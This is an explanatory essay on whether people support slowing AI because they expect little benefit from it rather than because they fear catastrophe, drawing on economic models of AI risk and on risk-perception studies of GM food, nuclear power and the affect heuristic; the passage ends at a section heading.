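# Whether Low Expected Benefit from AI Explains Public Support for Slowing It

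## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that normally requires human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. A handful of companies make the most capable systems, and stronger ones come out several times a year. When pollsters ask the public about this pace, many people say they would like it to be slower. Governments and companies are interested in that answer, but it is hard to know how to respond without knowing why people give it.

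The *catastrophe explanation* is that people favour slowing AI mainly because they think it is likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. Some researchers think that machines more intelligent than humans, with goals their makers did not intend, could kill everyone. The *low-benefit explanation* is that people favour slowing AI mainly because they expect it to do little good, for themselves or for society, and so have little to lose by waiting. Someone could want AI slowed for that reason without ever having thought about extinction. If the catastrophe explanation is right, convincing evidence that AI is safe should reduce public support for slowing it. If the low-benefit explanation is right, such evidence would not change people's minds, and support might fall more if AI produced a clear benefit such as a new cancer drug.

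A third possible explanation, probably a strong one, is that people worry about *ordinary harms* that the first two don't cover, such as AI taking jobs, spreading false information, eroding privacy or leaving schoolchildren unable to write an essay. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found job loss among the most prominent risks that people see in AI. Polls often merge such harms with the risk of catastrophe. When a poll asks whether AI "concerns" respondents, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits, each respondent decides which risks to count, so a large share could give worried answers even if almost nobody was thinking about extinction.

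Expected benefit also needs to be divided into the good a person expects AI to do for them (*personal benefit*) and the good they expect it to do for society (*societal benefit*). Survey evidence on jobs suggests how much these expectations can differ. Dreksler and colleagues report that most people in North America and Europe do not think AI will replace them at work in the next few years, yet people generally think it is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it.

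The policies also differ. *Slowing* is any policy that makes AI development slower than it would otherwise be, without ending it. A *pause* is a temporary halt to some or all development. A *ban* prohibits developing a specified kind of AI, with no set end date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would almost certainly doom humanity, argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Regulation is a much broader category than any of these. It includes rules that don't slow development, such as requiring companies to label AI-made pictures, so the general public support for regulation that Dreksler and colleagues found is weak evidence about support for slowing.

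### When waiting is worth it

A little arithmetic makes the relation between the explanations clearer. Suppose a person compares letting AI development run at full speed with holding it back for *d* years and then letting it go on as before. During those years the person does without the good that AI would have done, worth *B* a year, and escapes the ordinary harm, worth *h* a year. Waiting therefore costs (*B* − *h*) × *d*. In return, the delay may give people time to make AI safer, so that the probability of a catastrophe falls by some amount *D*. If the loss in a catastrophe is *L*, that fall is worth *D* × *L*. Slowing is worth it when

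*D* × *L* > (*B* − *h*) × *d*.

Suppose the loss *L* is 1,000, the delay *d* is one year and the ordinary harm *h* is 2 a year, with benefits, harms and losses all measured in the same unit. Someone who expects a benefit of 12 a year gives up a net 10 by waiting, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point. Someone who expects a benefit of 3 gives up a net 1, so the reduction only has to exceed 0.1 percentage points. Someone who expects a benefit of 1 would want the delay even if certain that AI could never cause a catastrophe, because the ordinary harm is larger than the benefit.

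The less benefit a person expects from AI, the lower the risk of catastrophe at which they would favour slowing it, so low expected benefit and concern about catastrophe can both explain the same person's support. For example, someone who expects a benefit of 3 and thinks a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5% would support the pause. They would stop supporting it if they came to expect a benefit of 12 or decided that the pause made AI no safer. Since their support depends on both beliefs, it makes little sense to ask which one is the real reason.

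*D* can be zero even for a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, for example because they think rivals abroad would carry on during a pause. Surveys commonly ask how likely a catastrophe is, but the answer sets only an upper limit on *D*. The catastrophe explanation also requires people to believe that slowing AI would help. Expected benefit and ordinary harm affect support for slowing only through the difference between them, so a person who expects a benefit of 12 and a harm of 11 will favour exactly the same delays as a person who expects a benefit of 1 and no harm. The low-benefit explanation fits only the second person. Since a question about support for slowing can't distinguish the two, a survey has to ask about benefits and harms separately.

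An *L* of 1,000 is only an example, but there is at least one standard way to estimate *L*. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about 10 million dollars that American agencies place on a life, and calculates that an average American's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. If one unit is a hundredth of a year's consumption, *L* is 18,000. A net benefit of 10, or a tenth of a year's consumption, would then be outweighed if waiting cut the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. With a loss that large, differences in expected benefit matter less, because even people who expect a good deal from AI need only a slight belief that waiting would make it safer. Low expected benefit could therefore explain the most among people who barely hold that belief.

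### Having AI and having it sooner

The rule counts only the benefit a person would miss during the wait. Someone who expects a net benefit of 10 a year from AI for the next 40 years expects 400 in all, but would lose only 10 of it in a one-year pause. They would lose all 400 in a 40-year ban. On the numbers above, the ban would have to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with more than 1 for the pause. The same person can therefore consistently welcome a pause and reject a ban. A poll question about how much good AI will do overall measures something different from what a person would lose by waiting a year.

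In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers an extreme case of this. He counts only the interests of people now alive and supposes that an AI far beyond human ability could cure ageing, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choices are to launch such an AI at once or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the AI would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is one in three. But when Bostrom lets the launch date vary and lets safety work reduce the risk in the meantime, waiting is often best. The best delay grows with the starting risk, but it is mostly under ten years unless that risk is very high and safety work is slow. When the starting risk is low, he finds little or no reason to wait.

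Bostrom argues against waiting longer because some 170,000 people die every day, and the old and gravely ill may not live to benefit if AI is delayed by a few years. His model also shows a weakness in the simple rule, which treats the benefit *B* and the loss *L* as separate numbers. A catastrophe would destroy the better life that a successful launch could bring, so the people who expect most from AI also have the most to lose from a botched launch. This is why Bostrom finds that no improvement in the quality of life, however large, makes immediate launch the best choice in every case. High expected benefit is therefore a more reliable reason against long delays and bans than against short delays. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, in which case *D* might even be negative.

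### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The fullest economic treatment of the trade-off is *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1% figure for illustration. In his model, society chooses how many years to run AI, after which growth stops.

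In Jones's example, one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of losing all later years of life. He values a year of life at 250,000 dollars, a typical American figure, and puts annual consumption at about 40,000 dollars a person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In his model, running AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk, here 10%/1% = 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, because further consumption means less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have means more, so at some point running AI is no longer worth the risk.

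How soon it stops depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

The results are very sensitive to γ. If γ is 1, society should run AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a cumulative extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the risk worth taking is 2%. But if the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below the starting multiple of six, so society should never run AI for any of these values of γ.

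Jones then turns to a once-and-for-all choice between adopting AI permanently, at a single immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Here he adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also tries an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. The highest extinction risk worth accepting comes out as follows:

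| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the bottom row, infinite riches raise the acceptable risk only from 1.9% to 2.6%, while longer lives raise it above 25%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units, since death from cancer is as much a loss as death from AI, and that extra years do not lose their value in the way that extra purchases do. (Jones's August 2025 slides on the published version give the cutoff without longer lives as 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, slightly stricter than the working paper.) Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result on growth with a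 different model, in which extinction risk rises with consumption. They find that when γ is above 1, very little risk is acceptable however much AI speeds up growth.

The low-benefit explanation could refer to two quite different beliefs. People may think that AI won't produce much. Or they may think that it will make the world very rich but that this would do little for someone already comfortable; as Jones puts it in the slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". A poll that asks how much AI will benefit the respondent can't separate these beliefs, but an experiment might. If people value extra wealth and extra years of life in the way Jones assumes, news of medical advances should weaken support for slowing AI far more than news of economic growth.

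The model also implies that richer people should be more willing to wait, because extra consumption is worth more to poor people, who should therefore accept more risk to get it. This implication is a poor basis for forecasting poll results, since few survey respondents make the calculations that Jones's planner makes. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive.

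Two omissions limit what the model can show about slowing AI. It leaves out ordinary harms, so AI either makes people richer, and perhaps longer-lived, or kills them. It also does not let society wait while researchers make AI safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be the best course for as long as the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary and extension of the paper, adds a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year once AI is running. The pause was worthwhile only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. Otherwise it did more harm than good because it delayed growth. Gains reached 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses were around 0.4%. Houlden warns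 against taking the figures too literally, which seems right, but they illustrate how much the case for a pause depends on how far it reduces the risk.

### Level and variation

The high overall *level* of support for slowing AI and the *variation* in support from person to person can have different explanations. Imagine 100 people who all expect a yearly benefit of 3 and a yearly harm of 2, with the loss from a catastrophe still at 1,000. Each will support a one-year pause if they think it would cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty of them put the cut at 0.05 points, sixty at 0.5 and twenty at 2, so eighty support the pause.

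In a survey of this group, beliefs about catastrophe would separate supporters from opponents perfectly, while expected benefit would predict nothing because it is the same for everyone. Yet low expected benefit still matters, because if all 100 people came to expect a benefit of 12, the bar would rise to 1 percentage point and support would fall from 80 people to 20. Conversely, if everyone agreed about catastrophe and differed only in the benefit they expected, benefit would account for all of the variation in support, even though many supporters would drop out if they stopped believing that a pause makes AI safer.

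A survey taken at one point in time can show directly whether people who expect less benefit from AI are more likely to support slowing it, but it gives only indirect evidence about why overall support is as high as it is. It also can't establish causation. Someone who dislikes AI may rate its benefits low and its dangers high because of that feeling, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Both ratings would then correlate with support for slowing AI, even if neither belief caused that support. Experiments that change people's beliefs about the benefits and then measure support for slowing give better evidence of causation. People who expect large benefits from AI but still want it slowed are also informative, because the low-benefit explanation doesn't obviously account for their view.

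Researchers studied how benefits affect the risks people accept long before anyone polled the public about AI. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr used economic data to try to answer "How safe is safe enough?" He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing risks would show what people were willing to accept. He then derived mathematical relationships between risk and benefit. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, were among those who examined whether his quantitative results were valid. Starr's assumption is a strong one, since people may put up with risks that they never chose and would not choose.

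In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. Existing risks and benefits showed little systematic relationship, and the participants generally thought existing risks were too high. But the levels they called acceptable rose with perceived benefit. The low-benefit explanation requires this pattern, though the sample was small and unusual, and the study compared technologies rather than people. Benefit is also not the only influence on how people see risk. Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous.

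## Genetically modified food and nuclear power

The League of Women Voters study compared technologies with one another. A closer test of the low-benefit explanation compares people's views of a single technology, to see whether those who expect less benefit from it are the ones who oppose it. Researchers ran such tests on genetically modified food and nuclear power years before pollsters asked about slowing AI.

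### Food without an obvious use

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly. Many Europeans opposed it in the 1990s, although official risk assessments found no dangers specific to it. Experts tended to assume the benefits were obvious, so they concluded that the public was misjudging the risks and needed better information about them. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, suspected that many opponents saw no benefit in GM food.

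The idea came partly from group discussions in ten European countries. People asked why anyone would alter food that was already wholesome and plentiful. They had similar doubts about breeding pigs to supply organs for transplant, since it might be easier to persuade more people to carry donor cards. But they generally welcomed medical uses of biotechnology, which they thought would relieve pain and cure illness.

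Small discussion groups can't show how common a view is, so Gaskell and colleagues used the Eurobarometer, a regular series of surveys across Europe. Its 1999 survey on biotechnology covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Interviewers described GM food as food made with modern biotechnology, for example to raise its protein content, make it keep longer or change its taste. They asked respondents whether it should be encouraged, and how far they agreed that it "will bring benefits to many people" and that it "poses no risk to future generations". Gaskell and colleagues used the answers about benefits and risk to sort people into four groups.

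| Group | Sees a benefit | Sees a risk | Share of respondents | Wanted GM food encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

The percentages are based on 4,524 people and exclude anyone who answered "don't know" or was neutral, so they describe only Europeans with a definite view.

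Among people who saw a risk, support was 35 percentage points higher if they also saw a benefit. Seeing a risk was associated with 29 points less support among people who saw a benefit, but only 10 points less among people who saw no benefit.

A rough estimate from the table suggests that persuading people that GM food was useful would have raised overall support far more than persuading them that it was safe. Across all four groups, about 33% wanted GM food encouraged. If every sceptic had come to see a benefit, still seen a risk and answered as the trade-off group did, support would have risen to about 55%. If the sceptics had instead stopped seeing a risk, still seen no benefit and answered as the uninterested group did, it would have risen only to about 39%.

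That calculation wrongly assumes that the sceptics differ from the other groups only in the belief being changed. Compared with the trade-off group, they were more often women and had less trust in how government, industry and shops were handling biotechnology. They also did worse on a ten-question biology quiz and expected fewer technologies, from a list that included the internet and space exploration, to improve life. Sceptics who learned of one useful GM crop might therefore remain sceptical.

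### Deciding on benefit alone

Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may follow what decision theorists call a lexicographic rule, which means considering one question first and others only if the first doesn't settle the matter. They would first ask whether GM food is useful. If they thought it wasn't, they would reject it without considering its risks, so reassurance about safety would have no effect on them. If they thought it was useful, they would weigh the benefit against the risk.

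If some people do decide in this way, beliefs about risk should make less difference to support among those who see no benefit. Gaskell and colleagues found this pattern for GM food. Among respondents who strongly agreed that it would bring benefits, those who saw the most risk scored about 0.7 points lower on a four-point scale of support than those who saw the least. Among respondents who saw no benefit, the gap was only about 0.3 points. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for trust, knowledge, gender, education and optimism about technology.

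The evidence for a separate way of deciding is thin. Letting the effect of risk depend on benefit raised the share of variation in support that the model explained from 27.0% to 27.3%. A simpler explanation is that people who see no benefit are already near the bottom of the support scale, so believing there is a risk can't lower their support much. Gaskell and colleagues are also cautious. They proposed the rule after seeing the data and had no separate measure of how much weight people gave to risk and benefit. They add that the groups may just weigh the two differently.

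Fear of risk can't explain the views of the 6% who saw neither benefit nor risk. Only 27% of them wanted GM food encouraged, as the low-benefit explanation would predict. But they number only about 270, and Gaskell and colleagues dropped them from the later analysis, suspecting that they had no real opinion. Most of the opposition came from people who saw a risk and no benefit. By the table's figures, about nine in ten of those who did not want GM food encouraged saw a risk in it, and about eight in ten saw no benefit.

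The wording of the risk question may also have made risk look less important than it was. Someone who thinks GM food carries a tiny risk should disagree that it "poses no risk", and so should someone who thinks it is very dangerous. Because the question groups these people together, it will predict support poorly even if the size of the risk matters a great deal to them. But Gaskell and colleagues got much the same results with other pairs of questions from the survey, including one that asked whether GM food was risky for society, so wording is unlikely to be the full explanation.

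Support also depended on whether people found a technology morally acceptable. In earlier work on the same survey, the team predicted support for each of seven biotechnologies from whether people thought it useful, risky and morally acceptable. The standardised coefficients were between 0.5 and 0.7 for usefulness and moral acceptability, and typically between 0.2 and 0.35 for risk. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which support differs when that predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others are held fixed. The team found a sizeable group who supported a technology despite seeing a risk in it, but no comparable group who supported GM food while thinking it useless or immoral. Moral acceptability was therefore about as necessary for support as usefulness was. A survey on AI that covers only risks and benefits could miss moral objections.

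Americans also answered the Eurobarometer questions, and 69% called GM food useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues think this difference may be one of the more important reasons Americans were more favourable to it. However, *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification* (2013), a meta-analysis of 70 articles, found that people in Europe saw both more risk and less benefit in such uses than North Americans did, so either belief could explain the difference in support.

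### Swiss opinion before and after Fukushima

Europeans judging GM food in 1999 had seen no disaster from it, so its risks were fairly abstract to them. Nuclear power allows a harder test, because in March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. If fear of an accident decides people's view of nuclear power, a real accident should make risk count for more and benefit for less.

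Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the accident and again directly after it. They measured acceptance of nuclear power stations, perceived risks and benefits, and related trust. In their model, trust affects how much benefit and risk a person sees, and those two perceptions determine whether the person accepts nuclear power.

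After the accident, people were less accepting of nuclear power, less trusting and more negative about both its risks and its benefits. But the relations between these beliefs seemed unchanged. Perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted acceptance both before and after the accident. Trust strongly affected both perceptions each time, and people's trust before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards. Visschers and Siegrist concluded that discussing the benefits was most likely to affect acceptance, even after a severe accident, but their survey only observed opinions, so it can't show that such a discussion would work.

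A second Swiss study supports the low-benefit explanation more strongly because it examined why some supporters of nuclear power became opponents or undecided. For *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 people by telephone about 15 months before the Fukushima accident and again about 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but this did not explain why supporters became opponents. Changes in perceived benefit were mainly responsible.

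Perhaps not many people changed sides. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people through three postal surveys, in autumn 2010, March 2011 and October 2011. Acceptance fell moderately on average, and people's answers were highly correlated across the surveys. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2018), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, found that Swiss views became only slightly more positive between 2012 and 2014, although they note that media coverage of nuclear power's benefits had returned to about its old level within a year of the accident.

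### How general the pattern is

Findings about GM food in 1999 and Swiss power stations in 2011 might not hold for other technologies. Bearth and Siegrist's 2016 meta-analysis, *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, statistically combined the results of 26 studies of new food technologies. It examined how perceived risk and perceived benefit each correlated with acceptance and with each other. All three correlations varied a great deal from study to study, so neither risk nor benefit can be assumed to matter more for every food technology. An average across the studies would also be a poor guide to a technology that none of them covered.

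Later work on food fits this picture. *Neophobia, Trust, and Perceived Risk in Consumer Responses to Sustainability-Relevant Food Innovations*, a review, describes studies in which attitudes to upcycled food and reactions to insect-based protein supplements were more closely related to benefit than to risk. It also reports that the relative weight of risk and benefit depends on the context. In all three surveys covered by *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology*, perceived benefit had the largest effect on acceptance. Trust affected acceptance partly through perceived benefit and perceived risk, as it did in Switzerland.

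Wang and Li surveyed 506 Chinese university students about nuclear power and separated its benefit to the energy supply from its benefit to the environment. Acceptance depended mainly on the energy supply benefit, so the kind of benefit people expect can matter as well as the amount. Together, these studies show that low expected benefit often goes with opposition and sometimes predicts it better than perceived risk does. They don't establish a general rule that could be applied to AI without asking people about AI.

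### Whether opposition comes first

The causation may also run the other way. Someone who already opposes nuclear power may say that it does little good because they oppose it. Or people may rate both its risks and its benefits according to a single feeling about it, which is called the affect heuristic.

One of the Swiss results gives some reason to suspect this. The accident in Japan did not change how much electricity Swiss reactors could supply, yet Swiss respondents thought less of the benefits of nuclear power after it. Perhaps a general dislike of nuclear power affected their view of everything about it. Or they may have been comparing it with other sources of electricity, which they now thought could replace it. *Public preference of electricity options* (Rudolf, 2014) gives little support to the second explanation. In that study, laypeople chose between ways of supplying electricity.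 Their preference for nuclear power fell sharply between February and June 2011, but their preferences for the alternatives hardly changed. Gas and imported electricity, which were expected to fill the gap during the move to renewable energy, were highly unpopular before the accident and remained so.

Siegrist and Visschers also asked their respondents to evaluate several future energy mixes with different shares of nuclear power. The answers depended strongly on what respondents had thought of nuclear power before Fukushima. If earlier attitudes can affect how people judge an energy plan, they can presumably also affect how people judge benefits.

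Gaskell and colleagues do not rule this out for GM food. They suggest that sceptics might react against the food almost automatically and base their beliefs on that reaction. They do answer a related objection, that activists and the media had spread false fears about GM food, which led people to deny its benefits. Their counterexample is the mobile phone. News reports often suggested that phones might cause brain damage, especially in children, but people kept buying them because they were useful. This shows that alarm about a risk does not always stop people from seeing a benefit, but phones are a favourable case for this argument. As Gaskell and colleagues point out, people choose to use a phone, whereas the labelling of GM food was in dispute. A phone's owner also sees its benefits every day, so frightening news would have to compete with direct experience.

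The best evidence against the idea that a single feeling sets both ratings comes from Swiss respondents who changed sides on nuclear power. If the idea were right, those who turned against nuclear power should have raised their estimate of the risk and lowered their estimate of the benefit, and both changes should help to explain the switch. Siegrist and colleagues found that only the change in benefit did. This doesn't show which came first, because the two interviews were nearly three years apart, and someone could have turned against nuclear power and only later decided that the country could do without it. Visschers and Siegrist's longitudinal study can't establish the order either, because its model assumes that benefit determines acceptance, so an experiment would be needed.

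### From one product to a whole field

Even if benefit did come first in these cases, wanting AI slowed is a different kind of judgment from accepting a power station. It also differs from deciding what food to buy, but that is less of a problem because the Eurobarometer asked whether GM food should be encouraged, not whether people would buy it. A later experiment on food biotechnology, with 995 participants in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, asked about both general and personal acceptance of the technology. Believing in the benefits affected both, according to *Definitions, Perceived Benefits Affect Public Acceptance of Novelty Food*, a news item from ISAAA, a non-profit organisation that promotes crop biotechnology.

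But declining to encourage something is much weaker than wanting it held back. A person who thinks GM food is pointless and harmless has no reason to promote or restrict it. For that person, both sides of the rule for when waiting is worthwhile are zero. To want a delay, people need a further reason, such as a fear of catastrophe, ordinary harms or a moral objection. The GM results therefore support a modest version of the low-benefit explanation, in which seeing no benefit removes a reason to oppose slowing, but they give little support to the idea that seeing no benefit is enough to make people want slowing.

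AI, like biotechnology, is a whole field with many applications. The Europeans in the discussion groups liked medical biotechnology but disliked GM food, so their view of GM food would have been a poor guide to whether they wanted all biotechnology slowed. Similarly, someone may see no use in computer-generated pictures but a great deal in software that finds tumours. Their answer to a question about the benefits of "AI" may depend on which one they think of, but a policy that slowed AI in general would delay improvements in both.

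The benefit that counts is the extra good a technology does over whatever people would use without it. GM food had an excellent substitute in ordinary food, so people could easily see no benefit in it. The substitutes for nuclear power were less attractive. For AI, the substitute depends on the policy. If development slows, people can still use existing systems, and someone who is content with the chatbot on their phone may see as little need for a stronger one as the Europeans saw for food that keeps longer. A person can therefore get a lot out of today's AI and still expect to lose little from a pause, although present chatbots are no substitute for a cancer drug that only a stronger system could find.

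AI also differs in the size of the possible loss. Even a disaster like Fukushima leaves nearly everyone alive, but the catastrophe some people fear from AI could kill everybody. Expected benefit matters less when the possible loss is that large, so it could have been the better predictor for food and nuclear power but the weaker one for AI, at least among people who think waiting would make extinction less likely. The Fukushima accident also has no close counterpart in AI, though polls taken after the AI incidents of 2026 allow a loose comparison.

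## Experiments on how feeling ties perceived risk to perceived benefit

The research on GM food and nuclear power compared how well perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted people's views. That comparison only makes sense if people judge risk and benefit at least partly separately, and often they don't seem to. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge an activity or technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern was linked to people's overall evaluation, as those who liked something tended to call it both safe and useful, and those who disliked it tended to call it dangerous and useless.

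This is odd, because in reality risk and benefit probably rise together. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) hypothesizes that society would be likely to ban something that was very dangerous and did little good, so the dangerous things still in use should mostly be useful. Cigarettes are an obvious exception. The paper proposes the affect heuristic as the explanation for how people judge risk and benefit. A person's mental images of nuclear power, for example, carry good or bad feelings, and when someone asks how risky or beneficial it is, consulting those feelings is easier than going through the evidence.

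But calculation could produce the same pattern. Someone asked about the risk of antibiotics might subtract the lives the drugs save and report a low net risk. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling was the better explanation.

### Judging against the clock

Time pressure limits how much people can calculate, so if feeling links their judgments of risk and benefit, it should strengthen the link. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Twenty-eight students, chosen at random, had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

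The paper reports the correlation between risk and benefit in three ways:

| What the correlation compares | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average ratings of different items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| One person's ratings of different items (mean over people) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different people's ratings of the same item (mean over items) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The low-benefit explanation is about how people differ in their views of one technology, so the most relevant correlations are those across people for a single item. Time pressure roughly tripled these correlations on average. For alcohol the correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power from −0.07 to −0.30. The figures for individual items are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people, and the correlations differed significantly between the two conditions for only five of the 23 items. The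 difference between conditions in the correlations within each person only approached significance.

The results fit the affect heuristic. Among the unhurried students, however, a person's rating of a technology's risk only weakly predicted their rating of its benefit. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey on illegal file-sharing, also found weak correlations across people, −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many items. Finucane and colleagues suggest that this may be because Alhakami and Slovic's participants worked quickly through the ratings as part of a longer experiment. People answer many opinion polls in a similar way, so they may separate risk from benefit less than they would in a slow, careful interview.

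### Within persons and between them

The very strong correlations in this literature mostly come from comparing the average ratings of different items, so they provide little evidence about how any individual thinks. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedish adults about 64 activities, from reading to taking cocaine. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third rated both. Across the activities, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.86 when the two ratings came from different people and at −0.85 when they came from the same people.

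Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic, since the pattern appeared even when people didn't see the two questions together. But it would also appear if people judged risk and benefit separately and knew that cocaine is both riskier and less beneficial than a book. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from group averages. Among people who rated both, the mean correlation within a person was −0.50, so the inverse relation does hold within individuals, though less strongly than in the group averages. In a second study, of 41 students, those who were better at resisting intuitive wrong answers on reasoning tests showed a weaker inverse relation. This fits the idea that a quick feeling shapes both judgments, but the sample was small.

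A much larger Swedish survey found the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 people about five food and medical technologies and measured their "need for cognition", roughly how much they enjoy thinking hard. Ratings of harm and benefit rose together among those who enjoyed it least, the group Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected to show the strongest inverse relation. For pesticides, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans was 0.42 among the 500 people lowest in need for cognition and −0.39 among the 635 highest.

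Some of the low scorers may have been agreeing with everything, which would make the positive correlations partly an artefact. The low scorers' average ratings of harm and benefit to humans lay between 6.7 and 7.4 on an 11-point scale for all five technologies, including pesticides and vaccines. The need-for-cognition scale would also have put people who agreed with everything in the low group. Eighteen of its 30 statements express a dislike of thinking, so someone who strongly agreed with all 30 would score 78, well under the cut-off of about 88. If so, habits of answering can hide an inverse relation, and a weak correlation between risk and benefit doesn't prove that people judge the two separately.

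### Changing one belief and watching the other

The second experiment by Finucane and colleagues tested whether changing one judgment would change the other. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. (The paper reports 213 students, but its four groups add up to 219.) They then read a short text about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described federal regulators on site and plants built to resist accidents, but did not mention the benefits of nuclear power.

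After reading that text, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the rating that the text didn't address moved in the predicted direction in ten of twelve cases. Both exceptions involved texts that described the benefits as low.

Individual responses were much less consistent than the averages suggest. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a rating changed it in the intended direction. When one did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the wrong way 23% of the time. So the two judgments are linked, but only loosely. The students had also answered the same questions minutes earlier, and some may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

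Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 adults, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance and excluded people who guessed the hypothesis. The table shows the average change, in points on the ten-point scale, in the rating that the text did not address.

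| What the text said | Predicted change in the other rating | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. The fourth failed, even though readers of the low-benefit texts lowered their ratings of benefit considerably. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefit may be too dull to change how people feel. Or people may sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

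The asymmetry is a problem for the low-benefit explanation. If AI resembles these technologies, people who come to fear it will also come to expect less good from it. A survey would then find low expected benefit among the people who want AI slowed, even if fear came first and was the only reason they wanted it slowed. There is much less reason to suspect that people first decide AI is useless and then conclude that it is dangerous.

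### Whether the link is really a feeling

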